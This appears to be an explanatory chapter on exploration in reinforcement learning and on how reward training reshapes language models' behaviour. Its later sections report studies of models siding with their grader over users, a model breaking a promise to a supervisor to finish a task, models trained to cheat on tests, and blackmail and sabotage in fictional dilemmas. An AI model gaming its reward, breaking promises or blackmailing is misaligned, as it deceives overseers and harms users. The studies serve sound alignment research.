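A curiosity bonus can run out before the learner has explored further from a promising place, and the learner may then forget how to get back. The archive prevents this. Returning to a place before exploring from it also keeps random moves from taking the learner off a difficult route.

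*Go-Explore* (2019) reports that its search stage averaged 57,439 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. That score isn't comparable with the 8,152 from the random-network bonus, because the search used a version of the game with no randomness. A second stage uses the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy to cope with randomness. In the paper's examples, this training failed with one demonstration and succeeded with ten.

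The designer supplies prior knowledge by deciding what counts as a new kind of state. Go-Explore can group similar states into cells by shrinking the screen to a coarse image. This takes no knowledge of the particular game, but it assumes that the important differences are still visible in the small image.

The designer of the key-and-door grid might group states by square and ignore whether the learner has the key. When the learner carries the key away, the algorithm then saves nothing new, because every square the learner crosses is already in the archive. The learner has to get from the key through the door in a single burst of exploration, which takes at least seven correct moves in a row if the door is six moves from the key. Grouping by both square and key would save its progress after each correct move. Too fine a grouping causes the opposite problem, since every picture on a noisy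 television would count as a new cell.

Leaving out the bonus didn't prevent exploits either. The search found a little-known bug in the game's treasure room, and the researchers had to discard routes that used it so it wouldn't inflate their scores.

### What each repair protects, and its price

| Repair | Does it keep the best policies? | Can the learner collect the bonus instead of doing the task? | Can it recover from a misleading bonus? | Effect on learning speed |
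|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Yes, once the weight is zero | Until then | If enough training remains | Lost its early gains in *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Deduction at the end | Yes, if bonuses don't depend on later moves | Not over a whole attempt | In principle | Faster on two of three DoorKey settings; no learning in very long attempts |
| Correcting the bonus where it changes the choice | Yes, with accurate values | Only where it doesn't change the choice | If the task values become accurate | Best version beat the plain bonus |
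| Potential on experience | Nearly, after enough training | Only while φ can still rise | Yes, once φ levels off | Faster in Mountain Car; long games untested |
| Discounting chance | No guarantee while there is more to learn | Yes, by learning useless things | Once it has learned them | Much better exploration near a television |
| Separate exploring policy | Yes, for the task policy | The explorer can; the task policy can't | If the explorer's data still cover the task | Depends on how much of the data is useful |
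| Go-Explore | Yes, if the second stage uses only the task's reward | There is no bonus | A bad grouping may hide the way forward | Very fast search, but it needs a reliable way back and a second stage |

None of these repairs addresses the fourth question, whether a learner can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Exploring every corner of a CoinRun level doesn't help if the coin is always by the same wall. Curiosity could even add a wrong goal, because a learner that earned bonuses for picking things up early in training might keep doing so after the bonuses ended, as long as it lost little or no reward by doing so in the training levels.

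## Language models: what survives when a trained starting policy meets a simple reward?

A learner that explores out of curiosity and then trains only on the task's reward uses the policy it learned while exploring as its starting policy. Language models follow the same order, with far more prior knowledge. A model first learns to predict human text (pretraining) and then to copy worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). It then begins reinforcement learning, often with a reward of 1 if a program confirms that the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This reward provides almost no information about how to reason, write or treat people, so the designer has to supply that knowledge through the starting policy. Language models are therefore the largest test so far of Sutton and Barto's advice.

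The toy model of equally rewarded actions predicts that a starting policy affects the final behaviour only where actions earn equal reward, because with enough training an alternative with even slightly higher reward should replace the supplied behaviour.

### From human games to puzzle rewards

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* rebuilt the whole process in miniature with chess, because the training text of ordinary language models is too large to trace. Its models had between 5 million and 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They learned in three stages:

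1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next move in games that people played online.
2. For fine-tuning, a pretrained model suggests several ways a puzzle might continue. A program writes these out as one line of text, followed by the best continuation. By copying many such texts, the model learns to consider several lines of play before it moves.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model writes out its own lines of play and chooses a move. A wrong move ends the attempt, and a right one brings the opponent's reply. The reward is 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise.

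The last stage uses GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem:

score of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a 1.6 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, so the starting policy largely determines which problems the model can learn from.

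In chess, the better a model predicted human games after pretraining, the more puzzles it solved after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on the amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

### Success in k tries

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance for one problem is

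pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning changes the chance of solving each one as follows.

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is much better on a single try, but it has lost the ability to solve problem B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems with one try each, but their starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 tries.

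With that many tries, a model could reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school mathematics set. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same on programming tests, which lucky guesses are very unlikely to pass.

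The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more likely, while distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, added new ones. But a solution that appears once in 128 tries is of little use to someone who can't tell which try is correct. The models were also fairly small, and the researchers suggest that longer training or better exploration might change the result.

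### Known moves and buried ones

Other researchers disagree. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pretraining into new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its starting abilities.

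The chess study directly tested whether training only sharpens the model's existing preferences. If so, each move's new probability would be proportional to its old probability raised to some fixed power. With a power of 2, for example, moves at 60, 30 and 10 per cent would change to about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, in the same order. The trained models fitted this rule only moderately well, and the best-fitting power varied greatly between positions.

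On hard puzzles, training raised some rare correct moves from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured, which helps explain why larger models improved on one try while their success in 16 tries hardly changed.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. In the chess study, a correct move with a 4 per cent chance counts as a discovery, but a model has about a 48 per cent chance of playing it at least once in 16 tries. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model could already find it. If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the chance of playing them all in a single try falls to 1 in 15,625. A model can therefore be able to find each move but almost never produce the whole solution. Training that makes it do so reliably adds something new in practice, even if the model could already find each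 move.

### Habits that make practice pay

A designer can help a model improve without supplying correct answers. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) studied four habits: checking results, going back after a mistake, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. Models that lacked these habits gained much more from reinforcement learning after a little fine-tuning on examples of them. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, as long as they showed the habits. The examples taught the model a way of searching, and the reward then favoured the searches that succeeded.

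Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, also found that wrong answers can be useful in training. They trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, which raised its average score on other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per question did worse, but fine-tuning caught up when it used as many attempts as reinforcement learning had, about 39,000 correct and 98,000 wrong. They suggest that the wrong attempts contained useful correct steps. However, the most useful examples came mainly from the model already trained with reinforcement learning, so this isn't evidence that designers can skip reinforcement learning.

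Two starting policies with similar scores can also respond differently to the same reward. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 50,000 recordings of an agent using a computer terminal. One version learned to predict only the agent's reasoning and commands, which is the usual practice, while another also learned to predict the terminal's output. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model on 89 new tasks.

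| Fine-tuning | pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning | pass@16 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's text only | 9.2% → 12.3% | 24.7% → 23.6% |
| Agent's text and terminal replies | 7.9% → 11.0% | 22.5% → 27.0% |

The first model solved slightly fewer tasks in 16 tries after reinforcement learning, and the second solved more. This agrees with Schaal's finding that demonstrations can help most when they teach a learner what its actions do. The differences at 16 tries are at most a few times the standard error, but they suggest that the narrowing Yue and colleagues reported depends partly on how the model was prepared.

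### Careful questions that cost too much

Reinforcement learning can also remove good habits that fine-tuning supplied. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on simulated patients. In one task, the model decides whether to renew a prescription. It can ask about findings such as declining kidney function before it chooses an action:

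reward = value of the action for that patient − 0.03 × number of questions

The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of good questioning and then applied GRPO with this reward.

| Stage | Average reward | Average reward in high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

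Reinforcement learning raised the average reward but made the model worse in high-risk cases than it had been before any training. Only 7 of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the fall of 0.163 in those cases lowers the overall average by only about 0.019, while asking 1.5 fewer questions avoids 0.045 in penalties per case. The reward therefore discouraged careful questioning, because every question carried a penalty and the cases where questions mattered most were rare.

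But a better policy would have kept asking questions. In a second task, diagnosing chest or abdominal pain, the best possible policy asks an average of 3.9 questions because the answers increase the expected reward by more than asking reduces it. Reinforcement learning from the original model reduced the number from 2.5 to 1.8 across three runs, probably because dropping questions was easier to learn than working out which ones to ask. An extra training reward for questions that reduced uncertainty raised the number only to 2.1, though it improved the average result.

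Reinforcement learning also failed to repair a gap in the fine-tuning examples. Murphy and Saenz left out 70 per cent of the high-risk examples for the diagnosis task. The resulting model usually did badly in high-risk cases, with an average reward of −0.285. Even so, at least one of its 12 attempts at each case was close to the best possible. Reinforcement learning with the extra reward for informative questions raised the average to 0.092, because the model avoided its worst mistakes. But it did not learn the good procedure that it had sometimes followed, and the share of high-risk cases with a near-best attempt fell from 100 to 14 per cent.

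These tests contained few high-risk cases, and most experiments used a single training run each. The researchers also set each action's value by hand, so the results concern how training changes behaviour, not how a model would treat real patients.

### Answers that switched to English

Reinforcement learning can remove a convention from a trained model even when no reward refers to it. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in English and eight Indian languages. After fine-tuning, it used the right script in 93.5 to 99.1 per cent of answers in one set of tests. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct mathematics, correct multiple-choice answers, valid structured data and correct use of office tools. The share of answers in English rose from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent on a test of finding answers in Indian-language passages.

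The model could apparently still read the passages. When it did answer in the right script, its accuracy roughly doubled, although those questions may have been easier.

This may not contradict the prediction, even though the reward did not score language and the starting policy strongly favoured the right one. English responses earned about 0.17 more reward on average during training, almost entirely on the structured-data and tool tasks. Some of that difference may come from the prompts that attracted English responses. If the language itself caused the difference, it could easily explain the change. In a two-action version of the toy model, an advantage of 0.17 raises an action's probability from 8.7 to 91.7 per cent in about 90 updates. An advantage of 0.01 would do the same in about 1,500.

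Training can also make a model follow a formatting convention more consistently, which can look like a new ability. The model's score on 5,000 mathematics problems rose from 51.0 to 85.8 per cent. Most of the increase came from the model more often putting its final answer in a box, where the checker looked for it. Accuracy among boxed answers barely changed.

Raj and colleagues tried two kinds of repair in separate versions of the model. One added a reward for using the requested language, an instruction-following task, and a penalty for repetition. With these changes, the model's score on the passage test rose from 36.5 to 50.4 instead of falling to 17.2. Because several things changed at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the language reward alone.

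The other repair did not change the rewards. In a later experiment, training against a judge model had damaged several habits, such as giving a short answer without putting it in a full sentence. The researchers trained the damaged model to match the word probabilities of an earlier version that still had those habits. This recovered 81 per cent of the losses on six tests, even though the training prompts included no translation or passage questions. The model also kept most of its gains in knowledge and programming, but some other scores fell by a few points.

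### Siding with the grader

A model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developer wants, as long as the grader and developer agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes. It found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader.

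For each belief, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One set might describe a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code and users who prefer single ones. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents that reversed the preferences. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

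gap = share using double quotes when the grader prefers them − share when the users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The model must be told that users prefer the opposite, because a helpful model told only about the grader might treat the grader's preference as the users' own.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please a grader, users or a developer. The method usually identified whom each model had learned to please. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

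They then tested four versions of o3 saved at different points in a run without safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between users, developers and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

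Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise less often than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Testing only under that condition would have made later training look like an improvement.

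The toy model allows two explanations. The early version already leaned towards the grader, and when two behaviours earn the same reward, further training tends to widen an early lead. Siding with the grader may also have earned more whenever the reward differed from what the developer wanted. The measurements can't distinguish between the two explanations, and they cover only one training run.

Training on flawed rewards probably adds to the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points respectively.

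### Changing the instructions instead of the reward

A designer who can't find every flaw in a reward may still be able to change what the model learns from it. In one method, inoculation prompting, the designer tells the model during training that a certain kind of cheating is allowed. A model that then cheats is following its instructions, so training is less likely to teach it to disobey instructions by cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

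Azarbal and colleagues proposed a related method, recontextualization, in 2025. It uses one set of instructions to generate answers and another to learn from them:

1. Ask the model for answers under instructions that discourage cheating.
2. Score the answers with the unchanged reward.
3. Replace the instructions with ones that permit cheating, and train the model as if it had written the answers in response to those.

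The model therefore practises behaving well even when its instructions would let it cheat. Azarbal and colleagues found that this made models less likely to write code that merely satisfied faulty tests, or to learn to flatter users.

Any cheating that occurs despite instructions discouraging it is still rewarded. Suppose a model cheats in 30 per cent of attempts under ordinary instructions and 3 per cent under the discouraging ones. The training data then contain a tenth as many cheats to reinforce. In the toy model, making a higher-reward behaviour rarer delays its spread but doesn't prevent it. The method could do more than delay cheating if the discouraging instructions keep working throughout training, but their effect may weaken as the model learns which answers get more reward.

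### Teaching reasons before rewards

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested which training examples make good behaviour carry over to new situations. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it then misbehaved, mainly in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

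| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No extra examples | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its values | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas, about 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples achieved as much as a set 28 times larger, although the AI in them only talked to a user and never had to act. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

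The researchers also found that good answers reduced misbehaviour more when the training examples placed them after an instruction to be ruthless, much as in recontextualization.

In other experiments, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well reduced its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues then trained versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning. The benefits of the documents persisted, and the models continued to improve.

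That reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it created no incentive to abandon what the model had learned. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. The experiments also used older models and a limited set of tests.

### Rewards that leave less open than they seem to

The prediction fits the persistence of Claude's training and, if English responses did earn more reward, the loss of Indian languages. It fits the diagnosis task less well, because training made the model ask fewer questions than it originally did, even though the best policy asks more. A useful behavior can disappear before the model learns to use it to earn reward, as happened with the *Minecraft* learner that forgot skills it would have needed later.

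The clinical and language results also show that a reward can favour behaviour its designer thought it was neutral about. A small penalty for each question was enough to favour haste, and a reward with no term for language may still have favoured English. Designers can check for such effects before training by sampling several answers to each prompt from the starting model, some with the habit they want to keep and some without it, and comparing the average rewards. If the answers without the habit score higher, further training will probably weaken it. Equal averages don't guarantee that the habit will last, because training may lead the model to a shortcut it hasn't yet tried.
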